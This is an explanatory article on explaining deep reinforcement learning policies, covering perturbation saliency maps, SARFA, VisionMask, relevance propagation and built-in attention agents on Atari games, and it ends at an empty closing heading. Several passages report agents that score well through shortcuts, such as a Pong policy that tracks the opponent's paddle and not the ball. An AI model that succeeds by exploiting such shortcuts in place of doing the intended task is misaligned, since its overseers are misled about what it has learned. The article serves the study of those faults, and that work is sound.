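# Explaining any deep reinforcement learning policy: methods, evidence and obstacles beyond Atari

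## What does it mean to explain any deep reinforcement learning policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions. The method is used to play Atari games and Go, control robots and fine-tune language models. But each network consists of many learned numbers, and nobody can tell from the numbers alone why the agent does what it does. Research in explainable reinforcement learning aims to explain the agent's behavior in terms a person can follow. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers in the field.

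### How a policy works, with Pong as the example

Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, remains a common test bed. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe the usual set-up in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*. The agent controls the right paddle and the game's own program controls the left. At each step the agent receives the screen image as its observation and returns one of six actions: stay, up or down, each with or without the fire button, which starts play after a reset. The reward is +1 when the opponent misses the ball and −1 when the agent does. The first side to 21 wins, so the total reward for a game lies between −21 and 21.

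The policy is the function that maps observations to actions, or to probabilities of actions. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, used a network that has all the usual parts. Each frame, reduced to 80 by 80 grey pixels, passes through four convolutional layers, which respond to local patterns in an image, and then through a recurrent layer of 256 units, which carries information over from earlier frames. Pong needs some such memory, because a single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. The last layer has n + 1 outputs for a game with n actions. The first n are the logits z, and a softmax turns them into probabilities:

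π(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

The one remaining output is the value estimate, a prediction of the rewards r still to come:

V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

The discount factor γ was 0.99, so a point a hundred steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one. The actor is the part that produces the action probabilities, and the critic is the part that produces the value estimate. The two can depend on different things in the same frame. For instance, once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, the action no longer matters, but the critic should predict a point.

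An agent that uses a deep Q-network (DQN) has no actor. The network estimates the future reward of each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

In all of these the action is discrete, a choice from a list. In continuous control it consists of real numbers, such as the torques on a robot's joints. Pong can be played either way. *CALE* (Farebrother and Castro, 2024) replaced the list of joystick events with three numbers for how far the stick leans, in which direction, and how hard the player presses fire. The network outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the agent draws its action from that bell curve. The game itself is unchanged, and in Pong the continuous agent scored about as well as a DQN. But an explanation of the continuous agent has to account for a lean and an angle without a list of alternatives to compare.

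### Why a good score is not enough

In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down with a small delay. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured a correlation above 99% between the heights of the ball and that paddle. A policy can therefore win by lining up its own paddle with the opponent's and making little use of the ball. The researchers noticed this because their agent's last stage was a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests on named quantities, and the tests compared the two paddles.

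They then made the opponent invisible, though it kept playing, and tested ordinary deep agents trained on the normal game. Scores fell to the level of random play. Heatmaps for these agents had marked the ball and both paddles as important, roughly as one would hope.

Hiding the opponent also makes the image unfamiliar, which can impair a network even if it has learned no shortcut. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) argue against this explanation in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, pointing out that performance also drops when the opponent stays visible and only its behaviour changes. The game is also still playable without the opponent's position. When Delfosse and colleagues withheld that information from their tree-based agent, it learned to play both the normal game and the version with the invisible opponent.

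Blüml and colleagues then modified other Atari games, choosing changes that make a game easier because a lower score on a harder game would prove little. On 15 games, they compared agents with more than 120 people who had practised for 10 to 15 minutes. People scored higher on 13 of the modified games. IMPALA, the most robust of the deep agents, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15. Each of these networks learns a single game, so the result is weak evidence about much larger systems. But it shows that a policy can score highly in its training environment for the wrong reasons.

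An agent with a good score can have other faults too. Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts the next observations, and practise inside its predictions. Lu and colleagues took five such agents, froze their world models and trained new policies from scratch inside them. One agent, STORM, had averaged 18.7 points in real Pong, but the policy trained inside its frozen world model scored −21, the worst possible score. When they ran the five models with an outside policy, they saw balls vanish, bounce off nothing or change direction for no reason. They trained only one copy of each agent, so the figures may shift, but all five showed a large gap.

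### The aim of 2017 and its two wordings

In the abstract of their 2017 paper, Greydanus and colleagues said their long-term objective was "to produce tools that explain any deep RL policy". The introduction limits this goal to understanding the policies of any deep reinforcement learning agent "that uses visual inputs". Both wordings appear in the same text, so the authors did not narrow the goal later. The 2018 conference version also includes the narrower wording.

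Limiting explanations to policies with visual input excludes a good deal. A simulated walker may receive only joint angles and forces, a list of numbers with no neighbouring pixels to blur and no picture on which to lay a heatmap. Many agents receive both kinds of input. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) study a simulated human body with muscles whose policy receives both vision and proprioception, the body's readings of itself. The restriction to visual input is still common. Saulières notes that most methods that explain a single action by the importance of its inputs use saliency maps, which work only where the state is an image. Even a purely visual agent may have a recurrent memory, which is not an image, and Greydanus and colleagues conceded that understanding it may take very different tools.

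The wider wording makes four demands, and a method can meet some of them and fail the rest.

- Any observation: images, joint angles, text, or several of these at once.
- Any type of action: a choice from a list or a set of real numbers. A method that measures changes in the logits needs a substitute when the network has none.
- Any architecture: recurrent networks, DQNs, agents with world models, and now vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.
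- Any task: Pong has three moving objects, and everyone knows which of them ought to matter. Few tasks come with such an answer key.

The 2017 evidence covered a narrow range of policies. The main experiments used three games (Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders), one network design, one training algorithm and only discrete actions.

An explanation method can meet the demand about architecture by ignoring the architecture. Saulières calls a method model-agnostic if it treats the agent as a black box and works from its observed behaviour, or from a surrogate policy, a simpler model that imitates the agent. Such a method applies to nearly any agent, but it may describe what the agent does and miss how the network arrives at it.

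### What there is to explain

"Explain" needs defining as much as "any" does. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) sorts explanation methods into four levels.

Feature-level methods try to identify which part of the observation mattered. In Pong, this might be the pixels around the ball. The heatmaps of Greydanus and colleagues are an example of this approach.

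State-level methods try to identify which moments mattered. StateMask, for example, trains a second network to make the agent act randomly at some steps while keeping the final reward as close as possible to the original. Steps where random actions don't lower the reward count as unimportant. In Pong, many of these steps would probably occur while the ball is moving away from the agent.

Dataset-level methods try to identify which training experiences shaped the policy. Influence functions, for example, estimate how the network's parameters would change if one training example were given more weight or removed. Cheng and colleagues report that researchers who tried them on language models got poor results, possibly because the estimates need rough approximations for models that large.

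Model-level methods are meant to explain how the policy as a whole works. Some give the policy a form that people can read, such as a decision tree. Cheng and colleagues also class sparse autoencoders as model-level methods. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another network's activations as a few features from a large dictionary.

The four levels are one of several schemes, none of them standard. Saulières instead classifies works by what they explain, and counts 176 that explain a whole policy, 90 that explain a single action and only 13 that explain a sequence of actions, even though reinforcement learning is about sequences of decisions.

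At any level, an explanation can be clear and still be wrong about the network. Fidelity is how accurately an explanation reflects what the policy computes or does. According to Cheng and colleagues, the common test is to disturb the features or moments that the explanation ranks highest and measure how far the agent's performance falls. If two methods each pick the same number of pixels, the one whose pixels cause the larger drop has the higher fidelity. However, of the 238 papers in Saulières's survey that belong squarely to the field, only 55 compare their explanations with those of another method.

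### Post-hoc and built-in explanations

Explanations can also be post-hoc or intrinsic, terms that *TREX* (2026), a paper on agents with several objectives, defines in line with common usage. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to an agent after training. An intrinsic, or built-in, explanation comes from the design of the agent itself, as with a policy that is a decision tree. Either may be local, about one decision, or global, about the agent's behaviour overall.

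Taken literally, the 2017 aim calls for post-hoc methods, because someone who wants to understand a finished network cannot go back and redesign it. But the Pong case supports building the explanation into the agent, since the tree exposed a shortcut that the heatmaps had not. The tree-based agents also matched or beat ordinary deep agents on all nine Atari games that Delfosse and colleagues tried. However, the researchers gave them the position of every object, almost error-free, from the game's memory, and a robot's camera does not provide such data. A tree also explains only the agent that contains it, so Delfosse and colleagues had to hide the opponent and watch the scores to learn whether ordinary deep agents shared the shortcut.

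### Two meanings of "attention"

Researchers in this field use the word "attention" for two different quantities. Greydanus and colleagues wrote of the "visual attentional patterns" of their agents, although their network contains no attention mechanism. They produced saliency maps by altering parts of the frame and recording how much the output changed. Beylier and colleagues still used the word in this sense in 2025. Their "attention profiles" add up the saliency on each object, such as the ball or a paddle, or on each sense, such as vision or proprioception.

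In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) instead explain an agent through an attention mechanism inside its network, which acts as a bottleneck between what the agent sees and what it does. Such a mechanism computes a weight w_i for each part v_i of the input and passes on the weighted sum Σ w_i v_i. The weights are therefore part of the network's own calculation, and anyone can read them while the agent plays.

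One can compute a saliency map for almost any network that takes an image, whereas attention weights exist only in networks designed to have them. The two can also disagree, because a patch of the screen can have a large attention weight but hardly any effect on the action if later layers make little use of the weighted sum. Cheng and colleagues classify both as feature-level explanation and describe one built-in attention module as "producing saliency maps", so a figure captioned "attention" may show either.

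## How can blurring part of the input show what a policy relies on?

If a policy relies on the ball in Pong, hiding the ball should change the network's output, and hiding an empty patch of screen should not. Perturbation methods, such as the one used to produce the 2017 saliency maps, measure this effect one small region at a time.

### From a blurred patch to a map

The hard part is removing information without adding any. Covering a region with a grey square is simple, but the square has a colour and sharp edges of its own, and the network may respond to those. Greydanus and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that becomes more confident of an elephant once someone adds the grey square. They chose a blur instead. It smears the ball's pixels into their surroundings, so the policy gets less exact information about where the ball is. Their procedure for one frame has five steps:

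1. Make a blurred copy A of the whole current frame I with a Gaussian filter (σ = 3), which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood.
2. Pick a pixel (i, j) and build a mask M around it. The mask is a bell-shaped bump with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, so it is close to 1 at the centre and close to 0 about 15 pixels away.
3. Mix the two images pixel by pixel: Φ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M. The result is blurred around (i, j) and sharp everywhere else.
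4. Run the network once on I and once on Φ, with the same earlier frames both times, and compare the logits z and z′: S = ½‖z − z′‖². This is half the sum of the squared changes.
5. Repeat at every fifth pixel in each direction, then enlarge the grid of scores to the size of the frame.

On a frame of 80 by 80 pixels, the coarse grid needs 256 blurred frames instead of 6,400. The same blurred frames can be used to map the value estimate, using the score S_V = ½(V − V′)². The researchers laid both maps over videos of the game, with the actor's in blue and the critic's in red.

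The procedure blurs only the current frame. If the recurrent layer already carries the ball's position and speed from earlier frames, the ball can score low even though the policy depends on it. Empty space scores low because blurring a patch of uniform colour doesn't change it.

### Gradients and relevance propagation

Before 2017, researchers who made saliency maps for deep reinforcement learning agents mostly used the gradient, also called the Jacobian. For an output f and a pixel x_i, the saliency is ∂f/∂x_i, the rate at which the output changes for a tiny change in the pixel. This definition is exact, and one backward pass computes the saliency of every pixel.

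Greydanus and colleagues found the Jacobian maps hard to interpret over whole games. They hypothesized that this is because the gradient picks out whichever change of pixels moves the output fastest, and that change often leads to an image that could never appear on the screen. A blur moves the image in a direction that makes visual sense. The difference z − z′ approximates the gradient along that direction, and S is proportional to the squared size of that difference. Their evidence against the Jacobian was a side-by-side comparison by eye, which can show that one map is easier to read but not that it describes the network more accurately.

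Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards from the output, but it divides up the output's value instead of measuring its rate of change. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it for image classifiers. The output f(x) is the total relevance. Each neuron k passes its relevance R_k down to the neurons that feed it, and neuron i receives the share

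R_{i←k} = R_k · a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk

where a_i is the activation of neuron i and w_ik is the weight of its connection to k. A neuron's own relevance is the sum of the shares it receives. Suppose a neuron has relevance 1 and two inputs that contribute 3 and 1 to it. They receive 0.75 and 0.25. If the contributions are 3 and −1, the shares are 1.5 and −0.5, which again add up to 1. The total therefore stays the same from layer to layer, and the pixel scores at the bottom add up to f(x). When the contributions cancel out, the denominator is zero and the rule needs a correction. Bach and colleagues define LRP by its constraints and not by one algorithm, so different versions can satisfy them and still give different maps. One version for reinforcement learning agents, which Saulières describes, follows only the most active neuron in each convolutional layer to get a more compact map.

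LRP and gradient methods need access to the inside of the network, whereas the blur method needs only inputs and outputs. But LRP takes less computation than blurring because it doesn't need a separate run for every patch. Beylier and colleagues made LRP their main method partly for this reason and partly because its maps are usually sharper than gradient maps. Since nobody has a correct map to check these against, they also repeated their key results with two gradient methods and a perturbation method.

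### When a high score means no change in behaviour

The score S counts every change in the logits, including changes that have no effect on the action. A policy with three actions might have logits (2.0, 1.0, 0.5), which the softmax turns into a probability of 0.63 for the first action. If blurring one patch lowers the first logit to 1.4 and leaves the others unchanged, then S = ½ × 0.6² = 0.18, and the probability of the first action falls to 0.48.

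If blurring another patch adds 0.6 to all three logits, the score is S = ½ × 3 × 0.6² = 0.54, three times as high, so this patch would be brighter on the map than the first. But adding the same amount to every logit cancels out in the softmax, so the probabilities don't change and the patch has no influence on behaviour.

This problem also appears in trained agents. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) replaced the weights of a DQN's output layer with random numbers and made the maps again. The output layer turns the network's internal features into action values, so a faithful map should change a great deal. Maps made with the score of Greydanus and colleagues changed comparatively little. To find the cause, the researchers varied the blur and the score separately. Replacing the blurred circles with black ones made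 hardly any difference. Basing the score only on the chosen action made the maps depend much more on the output layer, so the weakness was in the score and not in the blur.

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) had already proposed a score for the chosen action, called SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution). SARFA uses Q-values, which are a DQN's reward estimates for each action. One of the paper's examples is a chess position in which the best move is a bishop move that traps a rook and a queen. Removing White's own queen makes nearly every move worse by a similar amount, so older scores mark that queen as important, although it plays no part in the trap. They also mark a certain black pawn, because removing it improves a different move.

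SARFA handles the two cases with separate terms. Let â be the chosen action, s the original state and s′ the altered one.

- Specificity is the fall in the softmax probability of the chosen action, Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â), where P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ_a exp Q(s, a). If all Q-values shift together, Δp is zero.
- Relevance measures whether the other actions keep their relative standing. A second softmax, P_rem, leaves out the chosen action. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P_rem after the change from P_rem before it, which is zero when the two distributions match. Then K = 1 / (1 + D_KL), which falls from 1 towards 0 as the other actions are reshuffled.

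The final score is the harmonic mean of the two terms:

S_SARFA = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The table applies both scores to the three-action example, using the logits in place of Q-values. The third row swaps the logits of the two actions the agent did not choose.

| Logits after the blur | Probability of the chosen action | ½‖z − z′‖² | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.4, 1.0, 0.5) | 0.63 → 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
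| (2.6, 1.6, 1.1) | 0.63 → 0.63 | 0.54 | 0 |
| (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) | 0.63 → 0.63 | 0.25 | 0 |

Δp mostly determines the SARFA score in all three rows. The relevance term has less influence, even though the formula treats the two equally, because a harmonic mean depends mainly on the smaller input when the two are far apart. If the first blur had also swapped the other two logits, its SARFA score would have dropped only from 0.256 to 0.252.

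Puri and colleagues tested whether the maps help people by asking 40 intermediate chess players to solve 15 puzzles. The players solved 57% of the puzzles without a map and 72% with SARFA maps. With maps based on the score of Greydanus and colleagues, they solved only 41%, fewer than with no map. The agent was Stockfish, a conventional chess program that searches through possible moves. The result therefore shows that the SARFA maps pointed players to useful pieces, but not that such maps show what a neural network computes.

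Huber and colleagues tested the fidelity of saliency maps on four Atari games. They began with a fully obscured frame, uncovered about 1.2% of the pixels at a time, starting with those the map marked as most important, and recorded how quickly the network's original output returned. When they obscured the frame with black, SARFA gave the best results in three games for explaining the advantage, which is how far the chosen action's value exceeds the state's value. It was less suited to explaining the state's value. The score display is a good clue to how the game is going, but none of the SARFA maps the researchers looked at marked it, while the other methods' maps regularly did.

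The ranking depended heavily on how the researchers hid the pixels. In Ms. Pac-Man, SARFA maps made with black patches scored 1.70 when the test also used black, but −0.74 when it used random noise, below the −0.22 of a randomly generated map. Maps made with blur scored 1.12 under noise and 0.23 under black. A perturbation map therefore measures how sensitive the network is to one way of hiding pixels.

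### What the first maps seemed to show

Greydanus and colleagues used maps made with the original score to interpret what their agents had learned. Their Pong agent beat the computer opponent in more than 95% of games, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. From watching the games, they thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But while the agent lined up the shot, the saliency maps highlighted little besides its own paddle, not even the ball. After the shot, the saliency centred on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves that works because the game is deterministic, and had overfit to this one opponent.

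That conclusion may be right, but the map alone does not establish it. A policy that follows the ball in its recurrent memory would also react little to a blur of the latest frame. The researchers could have distinguished these explanations by diverting the ball in mid-flight, but they did not try it. Atrey and colleagues later criticised inferring strategies from saliency maps without such tests.

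The researchers drew similar explanations from the maps for the other two games. In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted a single alien before the agent shot at it, which suggested that the agent was aiming rather than firing at random. In Breakout, a strong agent digs a tunnel through the side of the brick wall so that the ball bounces around above the wall and scores quickly. The critic's map began highlighting the tunnel's location abruptly, between one frame and the next, and continued until the tunnel was finished. The researchers, however, had expected the location to matter from early on.

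Greydanus and colleagues tested their saliency method on agents whose shortcut was known in advance. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, a row of dots that encoded the action a strong expert agent would most probably take, and trained new agents to predict the expert's actions. A control group saw dots with random values, so it had to use the game itself. After three million frames, all of the agents scored at or above human level and the researchers could not tell the groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps distinguished them in all three games. This is the best evidence in the paper that the method can find what a policy relies on. It is also an easy case, because the shortcut sat in a fixed place away from everything else on the screen, and the researchers acknowledged that the example was contrived. The shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues later found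 in Pong is harder to detect because it relies on the opponent's paddle, which anyone would expect to see highlighted.

The researchers then asked 31 university students to compare an agent that used the hints with a control agent, both playing Breakout. The students first watched plain videos and then the same videos with saliency maps. The share who picked the control agent as the one with the more robust strategy rose from 35.5% (11 students) to 58.1% (18 students). The share who picked the hint agent fell from 48.4% to 25.8%, and the share who could not tell stayed at 16.1%. Since every student saw the plain videos first, some of the gain could come from a second viewing. But after seeing the maps, about two thirds of the students named the hint pixels as the hint agent's main source of information, which supports the researchers' view that the maps helped. The maps were less clear about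 the control agent. The share of students who named the ball as its main source fell from 41.9% to 32.3%, probably because the maps also marked the paddle and the bricks.

Greydanus and colleagues also used the maps to look for faults in agents that played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Several partly trained agents seemed to track the emptied corridors as a stand-in for the player's position, and the maps barely marked the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the reward, and they found that being caught by a ghost carried no direct penalty, only the loss of a chance to collect more points. The maps prompted this check, but the finding could be confirmed without them. The researchers did not report retraining the agent with a penalty to see whether the maps would then highlight the ghosts.

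Finally, the researchers tried to extend the method to memory. A recurrent memory has no spatial layout to blur, so they shrank every number in it by 1% and measured how much the policy's output changed. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. In Space Invaders, they found no clear pattern. They doubted the Pong and Breakout result because the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that point, whether of memory or of the image. The test also shrinks the entire memory at once, so even a sound result would show only when memory matters, not what it contains.

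### Learning a mask instead of trying each patch

Blurring one patch at a time misses information that appears in two places. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so a policy may be able to use either. Blurring only one leaves the other visible, so both may score low. Puri and colleagues list this as a limitation of SARFA too, because it scores each feature independently.

VisionMask, a method from Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, trains a second network to choose all the pixels together. This explainer network takes a frame and outputs one mask m_i for every action i, with values between 0 and 1. The method then builds two versions of the frame. One keeps the pixels under the mask and replaces the rest with a reference value r, such as the background colour:

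s_i = s ⊙ m_i + r ⊙ (1 − m_i)

The other does the reverse and keeps only what lies outside the mask. The agent processes both, and its logits provide the training signal. Its own weights stay frozen. The loss has three parts:

- The contrastive part makes the agent choose its original action a when it sees only what the mask for a keeps. It also makes the logit of a higher under that mask than under the masks for other actions.
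- The entropy part pushes the agent towards equal probabilities for all actions when it sees only what lies outside a mask, since nothing useful should be left there.
- The area part keeps the masks small. Without it, the explainer could keep the whole frame and satisfy the other two.

The researchers compared VisionMask with five other methods on Super Mario Bros, three Atari games, the 3D shooter VizDoom and a driving simulator. In one test, they kept only the parts of the input that each method's map marked and checked how often the agent still took its original action. In Super Mario Bros, the agent did so in 95.9% of frames with VisionMask and in 16.9% with either SARFA or the method of Greydanus and colleagues, barely above the 14% expected from random guessing among seven actions. In the driving simulator, the figures were 98.1% for VisionMask and 97.6% for SARFA.

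This test favours VisionMask, because its training optimises almost exactly the same quantity. A map of squared logit changes ranks the pixels but isn't designed to set how much of each one to keep. A fairer comparison uses only the ranking. It adds pixels back, starting with the most important, and averages the probability of the original action as they are added. VisionMask again came first in all six environments, by a wide margin in Super Mario Bros (67.6% against 21.4% for SARFA) and a negligible one in the driving simulator (25.8% against 25.6%).

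A learned mask could score perfectly and still not show what the agent relied on. The explainer sees the whole frame and learns from the agent's reactions, so it could learn to cut out shapes that push the agent towards an action, even if the agent didn't rely on those pixels in the full frame. Editing the game is a better check. In one Super Mario Bros frame, the mask for "move left" covered a piranha plant, and when the researchers deleted the plant, the agent jumped right instead, though they picked such examples by hand. They also asked 63 people whether VisionMask's maps helped them understand the agent. Over 89% found the maps helpful, but the researchers didn't show them any other method's maps or test whether they had understood the agent correctly.

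VisionMask explains each frame with only one run of its explainer. However, it needs a new explainer for each agent, and training one requires thousands of recorded frames and passing gradients through that agent's network.

### What the formula takes for granted

The blurred copy A and the mask M require an image, so they cannot be used for a walker that receives only joint angles and forces. Even with an image, the absence of something important can cause problems. In chess, an empty file can be the reason for a rook move, but a method that removes pieces cannot score an empty square, as Puri and colleagues point out.

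The logits z require a discrete list of actions. SARFA depends on this list even more, because it separates the chosen action from the rest, and VisionMask produces one mask per action. Only the score for the value estimate works unchanged in continuous control, because V is a single number whatever form the actions take.

Choosing the mask size requires knowing roughly how large the important objects are. A standard deviation of 5 pixels suits a ball or a short paddle in an 80 by 80 frame. With a much larger object, one blurred patch may leave enough of it visible for the policy to act as before, and two small objects close together end up in the same patch. When Huber and colleagues tuned the blur method for their Atari agents, widening the radius of the blurred circle from 2 to 3 pixels cut its combined fidelity score from 3.08 to 0.94. The smaller radius took almost six seconds per map,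 over their three-second limit, so they used the lower-scoring 3-pixel radius in the main comparison. For chess, Puri and colleagues avoided choosing a patch size by removing one piece at a time, but a camera image isn't already divided into objects.

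## Can attention built into the network explain its decisions?

Researchers can design the network so that the image affects the action only through attention weights, instead of computing a saliency map for a finished policy. Mott and colleagues built such an agent at DeepMind in 2019, and developers of later Atari attention agents compare their designs with it.

### From a frame to four attention maps

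The agent turns each frame, a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels, into an action in six steps:

1. Two convolutional layers and a recurrent layer turn the frame into a grid of 27 by 20 locations with 128 numbers each. This recurrent layer keeps a separate memory for every location, which helps it track motion.
2. The agent splits the 128 numbers into a key of 8 and a value of 120. The key determines how well a location matches a query, and the value is the content that the location can pass on. (This "value" has nothing to do with the value estimate.)
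3. It appends 64 fixed numbers to each key and each value. These encode the location's position and form the spatial basis.
4. Another recurrent layer, an LSTM, holds the agent's memory of the game. A small network turns the LSTM's state from the previous step into four queries of 72 numbers each, the same length as an extended key.
5. For each query q, the agent takes the inner product with the key K at every location (i, j). A softmax over all 540 locations turns the results into attention weights that add up to 1: A_ij = exp(q · K_ij) / Σ exp(q · K_i′j′), where the sum runs over all locations.
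6. The agent multiplies each value V_ij by its weight and adds up the results: a = Σ A_ij V_ij. The LSTM receives the four sums, called answers, along with the queries, the last action and the last reward. Its output leads to the logits and the value estimate.

Suppose there were only three locations, with inner products of 4, 1 and 0. The softmax would give them weights of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the answer would be almost entirely the first location's value. Each of the four queries produces its own map of weights, which Mott and colleagues lay over the game screen.

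The spatial basis is necessary because summing over the grid discards position. Without it, the answer could include a ball but not its position. Each of the 64 numbers is a product of two waves, one down the grid and one across it, such as cos(πui/h) · cos(πvj/w) for a grid of height h and width w and frequencies u and v. A query with zeros in its position part matches an object wherever it is, and the answer includes the object's position. A query can also have zeros in its content part, to retrieve whatever is at a certain place, or combine content and position, for example to find enemies in the top left corner.

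### Why the sum is a bottleneck

Before the sum, the grid holds 540 × 120 = 64,800 numbers computed from the image, while the four answers together hold 736. The queries depend only on the LSTM's earlier state, so the answers are the only path from the current frame to the action.

Because the answer to a query is a weighted sum, training also favours attention maps that separate the things the agent needs to distinguish. If a query gives equal weight to a ball and a distant brick, the answer contains the average of their positions, which may be an empty part of the screen. However, the network can still use broad maps by storing different information in different channels of the values and recovering it after the sum.

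If a location has a weight of zero in all four maps, its value cannot affect the action at that step. This guarantee, which an ordinary convolutional network does not offer, is the main argument for reading the maps as explanations. But a large weight need not mean a large effect, and researchers still debate whether attention counts as explanation. Mott and colleagues themselves write that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making".

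Attention maps can also mark empty places, which the perturbation method of Greydanus and colleagues would miss. In Breakout, the weights first spread around the ball and then narrow to a spot on its path. When the ball crosses that spot, the paddle moves towards it. Mott and colleagues call such spots "trip wires" and found similar ones on both sides of the ship in Space Invaders. In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, the weights run along the corridors ahead of the player, which the researchers interpret as a search for safe routes. But these interpretations come from watching videos, as does Greydanus and colleagues' untested account of the "kill shot" in Pong.

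### Tests of the attention maps

An explanation built into the network would be less useful if it made the agent play badly. Mott and colleagues trained agents on 57 Atari games and measured human-normalised scores, on which 0% is random play and 100% is human level. The median was 407.1% for the attention agent, 284.5% for a feedforward baseline without attention, and 45.0% for a baseline with an LSTM. The baselines also used a deeper convolutional network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of attention, but it shows that an agent with the attention bottleneck can score well. The attention agent also failed badly in some games, such as Chopper Command, where it scored 12.3% against 5,885.2% for the feedforward baseline.

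The researchers then checked whether the agent responds to what its attention maps mark. They used Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine that shoots fish and rescues divers. At the start of a game, they pasted into the image a fish coming from the left, which never happens in training. The attention weights moved to the fish, and the submarine approached it, fired and turned away. The game could not remove the fish, which existed only in the pixels, so the submarine turned back and fired again. This shows that the fish's pixels caused the change in behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about the weights, because a network without attention might also shoot at a new fish.

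Mott and colleagues ran a more direct test by changing the weights themselves. The softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so many faint weights could together matter more than one bright spot. If one location had a weight of 0.2 and the other 539 shared the remaining 0.8 equally, each of those would have less than 1% of the largest weight and look black on the map, but together they would make up four fifths of the total weight. The researchers therefore set every weight below 10% of its map's maximum to zero, rescaled the rest and ran the agent 15 times with and without the cut on each of four games. With the cut, the agent kept 88% of its score in Breakout, 89% in Ms. Pac-Man, 116% in Seaquest and 98% in Space Invaders. The uncertainties range from 11 to 29 percentage points, so the researchers found no clear loss but could have missed a modest one. The result supports ignoring the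 dark areas in these games, though it does not show that every bright area matters.

Mott and colleagues also made blur-based saliency maps of the attention agent, measuring changes in the action probabilities instead of the logits. In their Ms. Pac-Man example, the policy saliency matched one attention map, around the player, and the value saliency matched another, along the paths ahead. This agreement is useful evidence, but it comes from an illustration rather than a count over many frames.

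Finally, they tested whether the queries need to come from the agent's memory. One variant learned queries that stayed fixed during play. Another had no queries and computed the weights from the size of each key. The table gives the human-normalised scores after two billion training steps.

| Game | Queries from memory | Fixed queries | No queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 903.6% | 225.7% | 547.5% |
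| Asteroids | 541.1% | 88.0% | 126.4% |
| Berzerk | 1,153.9% | 285.3% | 334.1% |
| Enduro | 274.7% | 274.8% | 274.5% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 414.3% | 198.4% | 199.6% |
| Seaquest | 28.2% | 1,435.9% | 49.4% |
| Space Invaders | 3,512.8% | 1,798.1% | 2,395.2% |

Mott and colleagues report that the variants did significantly worse in six of the seven games, but the final scores in Enduro are practically equal, which leaves five games. Fixed queries did far better in Seaquest, though that result may not be stable, since the same design scored 546.5% there in the main comparison. Overall, queries from memory seem to help the agent play, but they make the maps harder to interpret because the same frame can produce different maps after different histories.

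### Adding attention without a bottleneck

Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, made a much smaller change to the network. They inserted an attention module between the three convolutional layers and the fully connected layers of a standard Atari network. For each location, the module computes one positive number with the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), and multiplies the location's features by it. This increases the number of parameters by 8.9%. The "free lunch" in the title refers to getting a saliency map without lowering the agent's score.

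The researchers trained each design on six games with five random seeds and tested every trained agent on 8,192 episodes. The version with the module averaged 624 in Breakout, compared with 618 without it, and 6,634 in BeamRider, compared with 6,949 without it. Its average was higher in the other four games, but the scores varied widely. In Space Invaders, for example, it averaged 9,359 with a standard deviation of 13,230. The results are stronger evidence that the module doesn't harm performance than that it improves it.

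However, the network can still use information from every location. The features keep their full grid, the weights need not add up to 1, and a softplus never reaches zero. If all of the module's parameters were zero, every location would pass through with a weight of ln 2, about 0.69. Later layers can also amplify features that the module has reduced. A dark area on one of these maps is therefore weaker evidence that the agent ignores that area than a dark area on the maps of Mott and colleagues.

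When Nikulin and colleagues added a sum over all locations, the average score fell from 5,094 to 1,917 in Enduro and from 6,634 to 3,356 in BeamRider. They suspected that the network had lost information about position and suggested the spatial basis of Mott and colleagues as a possible remedy, but did not try it. The sum also shrank the network to about a seventh of its size, which may have contributed to the lower scores.

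A second version, Dense, was designed to produce sharper maps by having each location in its last convolutional layer cover a smaller part of the image. Its score dropped to 866 in BeamRider and 2,114 in Enduro. Dense had to include the sum to fit into a graphics card's memory, so the drop cannot be attributed to the sharper maps alone. In Enduro, Dense did about as well as the coarser version with the sum.

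### Comparing the maps with human attention

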